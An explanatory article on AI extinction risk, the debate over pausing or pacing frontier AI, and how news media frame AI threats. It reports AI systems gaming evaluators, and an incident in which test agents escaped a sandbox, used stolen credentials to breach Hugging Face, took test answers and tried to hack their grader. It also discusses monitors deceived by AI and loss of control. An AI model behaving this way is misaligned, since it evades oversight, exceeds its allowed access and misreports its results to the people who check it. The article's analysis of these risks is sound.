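# AI extinction risk in public debate, and the argument over pausing or slowing frontier AI

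## What do people mean by extinction risk, and by a pause or a slowdown?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Alan Turing suggested as early as 1951 that machines might one day take control, but the subject became a public argument only in 2023, when campaign groups collected signatures for open letters about it. By autumn 2026, some heads of the companies building the most advanced systems were also asking for slower progress. People disagree about how large the risk is. They also disagree about the remedy, often because they use "pause" and "slowdown" to mean different plans.

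"Existential risk" is broader than "extinction risk" because it also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control or most of their potential, for instance under a regime that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, so their risk estimates need careful reading. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to AI leading to extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and two people who both answer "10%" may have different catastrophes in mind.

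### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers arrive at them.

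Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the model. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve its next prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is a poor assistant, so in post-training developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Finally, they connect it to software tools such as a web browser, which can make it an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.

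A company can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish them. If it publishes them, the model is called "open-weight". Anyone can download and run it, and the company cannot recall it. A later pause in training would not stop people from running downloaded copies.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog that summarised the same survey, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025. A computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. Many proposed limits would cap training compute, because huge numbers of chips are easier to find and count than ideas. Such a cap would be imperfect, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Bengio and colleagues also found that recent gains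 came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when answering.

### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score, whether or not the developer wanted it. Bengio and colleagues give two small examples. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers were not right more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

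Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had started across the industry and had sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a range from mild forms, such as models that write code for filtering data, to the extreme of a model that builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervening or understanding. Amodei thought AI could not yet do the latter but might soon. Many people who worry about extinction expect this loop to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. They worry that the loop would move so fast that people would have less and less time to examine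 each generation before the next one arrived.

People who fear catastrophe usually have one of two routes in mind. One is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this could happen only if a system had the relevant abilities (deceiving its monitors, working alone for long periods, copying itself to other computers), a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and enough access to the world to do damage. The other route is deliberate misuse, in which a person, group or state uses AI to kill on a vast scale, most often in these discussions with a biological weapon. Solving alignment would do little to prevent misuse, since a model that reliably does what its user wants would also help a user who wants to kill people. The two routes can overlap, because somebody could instruct an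 AI system to escape control.

### Five proposals that people confuse

In 2023 a group of forecasters, researchers and activists who all thought AI was dangerous debated a pause, but they "couldn't agree on basics of what they meant by 'pause'", according to *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The confusion has continued. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague, and some newsrooms reported it as a call for a slowdown, as in ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story on a local television station's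 website.

At least five proposals are in circulation.

| Proposal | What it stops | For how long | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Development of AI far beyond the best humans; other AI continues | No end date | Governments, eventually of every country able to build it |
| Fixed-term pause | Training of models more capable than those that exist | A set period, such as six months | All leading companies, or governments that can compel them |
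| Pause triggered by a danger sign | Nothing at first; further capability gains once the sign appears | From the trigger until developers meet a safety condition | One company can adopt it alone; buying much time takes its rivals too |
| Slowdown, or pacing | Progress above a chosen rate | As long as safety work needs to keep up | One company for small steps; companies and governments for large ones |
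| Building the means to pause later | Nothing | No restriction until someone decides to use the means | Governments and companies, on measurement and enforcement only |

These categories overlap in practice. The best-known call for a ban is a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The ban would therefore have no fixed end date, but it could be lifted. The same group's letter of March 2023 is the standard example of a fixed-term pause. It called for at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model from the company OpenAI. The timing was based on the calendar, not on the danger posed by any particular model.

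A triggered pause tries to fix that. Astral Codex Ten called one version the "surgical pause". Its supporters would pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to study, and resume just before rivals catch up. If the nearest rival were two years behind, the ideal pause would last slightly less than two years. But it's possible that nobody will recognise the right moment or know the size of the lead. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more measurable version. As Jared Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based partly on how well their raw models predict text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

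"Pacing", the companies' own word for a slowdown, is the loosest of these terms. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach AI above a specified capability. Their definition is broad enough that a temporary mandatory pause is the first option on their list. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the methods into three kinds:

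- Input limits reduce the resources that go into making AI more capable. In an example from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and gives 51% to serving customers.
- Safety gates hold back further development until a company meets a standard. They are hard to tell apart from a triggered pause.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. One form is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

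The remaining proposal, which the 1,171 employees signed, is to give people the option to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that they need to. Joe Carlsmith (2026) calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Someone can support this while thinking that a pause today would be a mistake.

Any of these restraints can be unilateral, adopted by one company or country alone, or coordinated, adopted by several together. Competition puts those who act alone at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI leaders who thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, though no single company could slow down alone without falling behind. Amodei's plan includes both unilateral and coordinated steps. Anthropic committed on its own to "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors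 with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Common limits on the rate of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries to take part, with governments helping to overcome legal obstacles. A global arrangement would also require authoritarian governments to take part.

### How much time a halt or a slowdown buys

Suppose that AI progress runs at a steady rate, that a restriction begins in January 2027, and that developers would otherwise reach some worrying capability in January 2028. A complete six-month halt moves that date to July 2028, and every later milestone also slips by six months. Now suppose that development runs at half speed for two years instead. By January 2029 developers have made one year's worth of progress, so the capability arrives then, a year late, and so does everything after it. The general rule is

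delay = length of the restriction × (1 − share of normal speed that remains).

For the halt this gives 6 months × (1 − 0) = 6 months, and for the slowdown 24 months × (1 − 0.5) = 12 months. Although milder, the slowdown causes twice the delay because it lasts four times as long. It delays capabilities expected soon by less than the full 12 months. For example, a capability due in July 2027 would arrive in January 2028 under either policy.

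Six months is the maximum delay, because that figure assumes all progress stops. During a halt on large training runs, researchers could still test ideas on smaller models, and chipmakers could still improve their chips. If a third of normal progress continued, the delay would shrink to four months. Astral Codex Ten reported that most people in the 2023 debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway, in which case a halt might not delay them at all. Some also feared a "compute overhang", in which hardware would keep improving during the pause and companies would then use the accumulated gains all at once.

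Recent estimates suggest that most AI progress can continue during a pause that covers only part of the work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, reports the group's modelling in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group modelled a six-week delay to one pre-training run while other research continued. The median effect was to delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. On that model, roughly 94% of progress continues during the pause. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, had a larger effect. It delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures come from a model with wide uncertainty.

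The half-speed example has a different problem, because nobody can set the speed of progress directly. A government or company can halve an input, such as compute for research, but researchers will then drop their least promising experiments first, so progress may fall by less than half. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is also much harder to monitor than access to chips. The example also assumes a steady rate of progress, which recursive self-improvement would change. If AI systems doing research doubled the normal pace, "half speed" would mean today's pace.

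Supporters of both measures want safety research to continue, so somebody has to decide what counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather restrict some harmless work by mistake than exempt work that speeds up AI development.

### The main parties

Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in May 2023, want governments to halt or prohibit the most dangerous AI development. The companies that build frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, disagree about restraint, as do their staff. Amodei wants a slowdown but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that even a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone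 programmed one in. Critics focused on present harms think that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI already does, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Governments would have to enforce most proposals for a halt, pause or slowdown, and the US government has already shown that it can intervene. Fortune reported that US export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, though this restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones.

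## How did the call for a pause spread from campaigners to company heads?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction. None of them had backed the pause that campaigners requested two months earlier. They took more than three years to ask for slower development, and by then many campaigners wanted a ban.

### A letter and a sentence in 2023

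The Future of Life Institute dated its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a public, verifiable six-month halt by all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. The reason it gave was a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilisation.

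More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left. Most of the famous signatories came from outside the leading AI companies, but Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed.

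"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also set out a plan for the six months. Developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Policymakers would work on new regulators, on tracking large concentrations of computing power and on liability for harm. The letter cited OpenAI's statement from February 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the compute behind new models, and argued that this point had come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed, and told an audience in April that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause should fall.

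On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. The organisers said they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement proposed no remedy, so people with opposing views on a pause could sign it.

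Some company heads were already considering limits on the pace of AI development. A week before the statement, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had suggested, among other ideas for governing superintelligence, an agreed cap on how much frontier capabilities could grow each year. They meant the cap for systems much stronger than those of 2023, and they thought trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult.

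### Campaigners move from a pause to a ban

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI that same month, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Its members wanted governments to agree a treaty halting the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause of at least six months, but nobody could say how long PauseAI's conditions might take to meet.

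Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out their full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI system by training it and cannot choose the goals it ends up with. Those goals may match human wishes during training but diverge once the system is far more capable. A superintelligence with such goals would take resources that people need to live and would win any conflict over them. People could not learn from the mistake, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

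Anyone who accepts all of this would expect a six-month delay to achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore proposed a worldwide halt under a treaty, with international monitoring of anyone who owned more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. They also wanted to ban research into more efficient AI algorithms. If a country refused to shut down a dangerous data centre, they thought other states should be prepared to destroy it.

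The Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October 2025 was milder, since it called for a ban only on superintelligence and allowed for the ban to be lifted. Its reasons ranged from people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedoms to national security and extinction, and that range helped it attract an unusual coalition. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

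In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still described stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, as "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back.

### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about the mismatch in speed between AI and political institutions, which he compared to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The Anthropic Institute, a research body the company set up in March under its co-founder Jack Clark, went further on 4 June in its report *When AI Builds Itself*. According to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critical analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report warned of recursive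 self-improvement within two years.

Much of the evidence came from Anthropic itself. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. The institute also cited METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete on half of its attempts. That length had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours.

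Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, called the report a "bait and switch". He thought it mostly showed faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI improving itself. The code figures do have that weakness, because they measure how much code AI writes, not how much of the research it directs.

The institute's proposal for a pause was conditional. According to Fudan University, it called for the leading AI companies to set up a mechanism for slowing or pausing frontier training together. A company that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less for safety. Well-resourced developers in several countries, including in practice the United States and China, would therefore need to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify that the others had stopped. Clark told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.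 The institute planned to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to work out the options.

OpenAI was less enthusiastic that week. In a policy document of 2 June, it argued that only preliminary signs of recursive self-improvement had appeared, and that elected governments, rather than any one company, should decide the pace of development.

A security breach made the subject more urgent in July. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, and took the answers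 to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July, with 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Many of the signatories were very senior. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; and a Google vice-president for AI safety, Anca Dragan. Amodei was the only chief executive among the first twenty names.

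Like the Anthropic Institute in June, they said that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that people might then need "the option to buy time".

The signatories had different aims. In the comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines mainly wanted everyone to know that others also saw a possible need for coordination, and hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". As in May 2023, cautious wording had attracted people with different plans, but this time they had at least agreed to ask a government for the means to slow down.

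Pachocki (2026) made a stronger argument in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models had persuaded him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. He now had a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his judgement that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

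*An Alien Mind*, a long commentary by Mowshowitz (2026) on a blog post with the same title, sets out the technical reasons. Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, which he thinks matters more. The hard part is generalisation, or whether good values learned in training carry over to new situations. OpenAI had relied heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, to catch bad behaviour, but Pachocki thought this method was gradually becoming less effective.

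He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he did not think that would be enough and also wanted international coordination to hold developers to formal safety standards. In the longer term, he hoped to build AI systems that could do alignment research themselves, and OpenAI was prioritizing this over making its models better at mathematics. Mowshowitz objected that an AI able to do alignment research looks very similar to one able to improve itself. If that is right, OpenAI's main safety plan depends on building something close to the system that Pachocki feared.

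Two days later Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years pre-training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious company. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. He estimated that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to the newsletter *AI*, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's report (Parekh, 2026).

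Coxon's posts made an accusation without offering a plan, but a senior colleague's reply gave them extra weight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

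### Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. His first reason for changing his mind was that recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up progress. He thought developers should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

His second reason was the Hugging Face breach, about which more had come out since July. Amodei described a swarm of agents that behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Little damage resulted, but he thought a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. In 6 to 12 months, he said, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of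 hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to them.

The breach is good evidence that current training can produce agents that break rules to get a high score. It is much weaker evidence about timing, and Amodei presents the 6 to 12 months as a personal worry. His argument is also more modest than that of Yudkowsky and Soares. The disaster he describes in most detail is a crippled internet, with greater damage to follow if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails. Someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone might still think that is reason enough to slow down.

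His plan has three steps:

| Step | Who would act | What they would do | Position on 12 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outside inspectors continuing, employee-like access | Anthropic commits itself and asks governments to require it of others |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress | Proposal; parts need government support |
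| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as they can, given the difficulty of checking compliance | Proposal |

The steps do not have to happen strictly in that order, and Amodei expected some to be much harder than others. The first would not slow anything down by itself, but it would make it possible to check promises about pacing. Evaluators from an organisation such as METR would report incidents and examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. Examining training matters because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

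Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, rejected the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that bank regulators have an effect only because a government can impose serious penalties. Inspectors whom a company invites in have no such backing. Amodei's request that governments make the step compulsory would partly meet this objection, but only if the law also punished companies for what the inspectors found.

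The actual slowing would begin with the second step, which would need governments' help because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei was more guarded about the third step, saying that democratic governments should attempt an agreement with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei also explained why he now supported something close to a pause, an idea he had long rejected. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared using them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" for research on what goes wrong and how to prevent it.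 He believed that even an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

This argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but it only partly answers the March 2023 letter. The letter proposed spending much of the pause on safety protocols, audits and regulators, and that work can start without a dangerous model. Amodei also lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing, and that benefit was available in 2023 too. The argument also doesn't explain why he still considered a slowdown untenable in January 2026, when models could already work as agents. His two reasons better explain his change of view, since both concern events of the following summer.

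### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

The heads of three rival companies replied within about a day, but they did not all endorse the same thing. Altman went furthest. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes his post, in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He had been moving in this direction since late July. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he said then that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. But his public promise covered only the first of Amodei's steps.

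Musk, by then head of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his old view that AI more capable than people is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. It is unclear from this which parts of the plan he accepted. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Hassabis thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct". Musk was the only one of the three who had signed the letter of March 2023.

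### A different demand

In three and a half years, the best-known request had changed from a halt to a slowdown, and different people were making it. Most of the prominent signatories in 2023 could not have carried out the pause themselves, whereas Amodei and Altman could slow their own companies whenever they chose. The insiders also gave more specific reasons, citing automated research and a particular security breach, while the 2023 signatories had warned of a reckless race in general.

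Campaigners, however, had made their older demand stricter, so in some ways their position was further from the companies' in September 2026 than in 2023.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the non-profit Evitable, welcomed the calls for a slowdown but thought they were "not going far enough, fast enough". He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that the world needed "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". In July Krueger had called it "insane" to hand over recursive self-improvement to a system that was not clearly aligned. Amodei's definition of pacing would let companies keep training more capable models, although Pachocki and Hubinger had both just admitted that alignment was unsolved.

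The AI Futures Project made a similar objection after Amodei's second essay in November, in which he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland took him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. The group thought that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, because it did not believe that researchers were only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. That is far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. The two sides disagree more about how long alignment research would take to reduce the risk than about how small the risk should be.

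## How have news media and commentators portrayed AI as a threat to humanity?

News outlets often warn about AI but seldom about extinction. In a count of articles from 27 countries between 2022 and 2024, about 7% of those that reported harm from AI mentioned existential harm. Far more covered jobs, deception or legal rights. Extinction made headlines in 2023 and again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei published his essay. Many outlets changed what these people had written when they shortened it.

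### What a frame is

In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable to promote a particular interpretation. Willamette University's teaching page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes his list of four functions of framing, which are defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, though many sentences perform none. His example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, in which journalists presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

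On 30 May 2023, the New York Times reported the Center for AI Safety's statement under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The headline presents extinction as the problem and "A.I." as the cause. Because "A.I." is the subject of the verb, the technology appears to threaten people by itself, and the role of the companies building it is left out. The moral judgement is in "warn", which presents the industry's leaders as responsible people raising an alarm. The headline offers no remedy, which is fair, because the statement didn't propose a policy. An editor could have used much the same facts to write "Heads of AI Companies Say Their Work Could Kill Everyone". That version makes the companies the cause, and most readers would then wonder why they continue the work.

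### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Four studies have examined how news outlets write about AI's dangers. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) categorized the harms that journalists reported. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looked more closely at six countries. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined the lesson of each story.

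| Study | Outlets and period | Sample | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 websites in the US, UK and India; six months either side of ChatGPT's release | 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences mentioning AI | Software labelled the situations in each sentence; two people coded 400 sentences by hand |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 168 outlets publishing in English; January 2022 to October 2024 | 42,853 articles, of which 16,312 reported a harm | GPT-4o summarised and classified the harms; two researchers coded 1,060 by hand as a test |
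| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 115 outlets in the US, UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa; same period | 31,252 articles, of which 12,385 reported a harm | GPT-4o, using a list of risk types from MIT; the researchers coded 300 harms by hand as a test |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East; January 2022 to September 2024 | 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 others | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted each story's moral and tone |

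News coverage of AI became more anxious after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that recognises the kind of situation a word evokes, such as warning someone or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the "warning" situation became three times as common. The total number of articles also grew, from 132 a month to 842, so the number with danger-related language rose from roughly 50 a month to roughly 375.

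The researchers then coded a sample of the danger sentences by hand. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Specific abuses such as fraud explain much of the increase, but vague or unspecified threats from AI also doubled, to nearly 30% of the sample, so readers in early 2023 would have seen more claims that AI was dangerous with no clear explanation of how.

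Extinction came up much less often. Of the 16,312 articles reporting a harm in the 27-country study, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.24% mentioned existential risks, though an article could count in several categories. The existential group was about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. That category also included loss of control and AI-driven war, so the share about extinction must be smaller still.

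These percentages are rough. GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with the human coders' labels, and in some categories more than a third differed. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from collecting nearly three-quarters of the articles they had found. But the gap between 7% and 50% is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

The share of articles also doesn't measure prominence, since a magazine cover counts the same as a passing mention on an inside page. And a small share can still be a large number of articles. In June 2023, a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for articles containing both "existential risk" and AI, and found more than 2,000. So critics who felt surrounded by doomsday stories that year may have been seeing many of them.

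Coverage differs somewhat with an outlet's political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues also noticed that when American outlets wrote about AI safety failures, those on the right dwelt on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while those on the left were more likely to describe systems that don't work well enough, such as a chatbot with guardrails that users can easily break. The researchers gave examples of this contrast but did not measure how common it was, and the right-leaning group supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

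North American coverage of AI is unusually negative, but its coverage of other topics is often negative too. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8–14.7% in the other three regions. In the North American comparison articles, where AI was not a main topic, the share was higher, at 40.8%. North American stories about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as one about risk, privacy or fairness. That gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for negative tone.

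They conclude that much of the caution comes from a regional habit of negative storytelling. That seems plausible, but the prompts in the paper's appendix are about how a story portrays AI. If the models received the same question about the comparison articles, their answers are an odd measure of how negative North American news is in general.

### The recurring frames

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of people who work in AI. One of the three big debates they identified centred on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. They also cite four narratives in AI news proposed earlier by Gilardi and colleagues: existential risk, immediate harm to society, a balance of the two, and "effective accelerationism", which favours faster development. News stories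 and commentary about extinction tend to reuse a few more specific frames.

One frame is the insider who warns. The day after Coxon resigned, the newsletter writer Jack Hopkins published *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), whose headline continued, "His Safety Chief Publicly Agreed." Hopkins stressed that Coxon had worked on pre-training, where companies build their systems rather than market them, and told readers that nobody at Anthropic had denied the accusation. This frame is appealing because the speaker seems to have something to lose by talking. An insider is a good witness to what colleagues believe and how they behave, but working on a model doesn't automatically make someone good at forecasting humanity's fate. The frame makes it easy to confuse inside knowledge with forecasting skill.

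Journalists also like to quote probabilities. *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), in India's Open Magazine, said in its summary that some experts inside the labs "privately fear" a double-digit risk of extinction within a decade. That figure is a personal judgement, which may or may not be sound, though it sounds like a measurement. The word "privately" is also strange, since Evan Hubinger had published his estimate under his own name.

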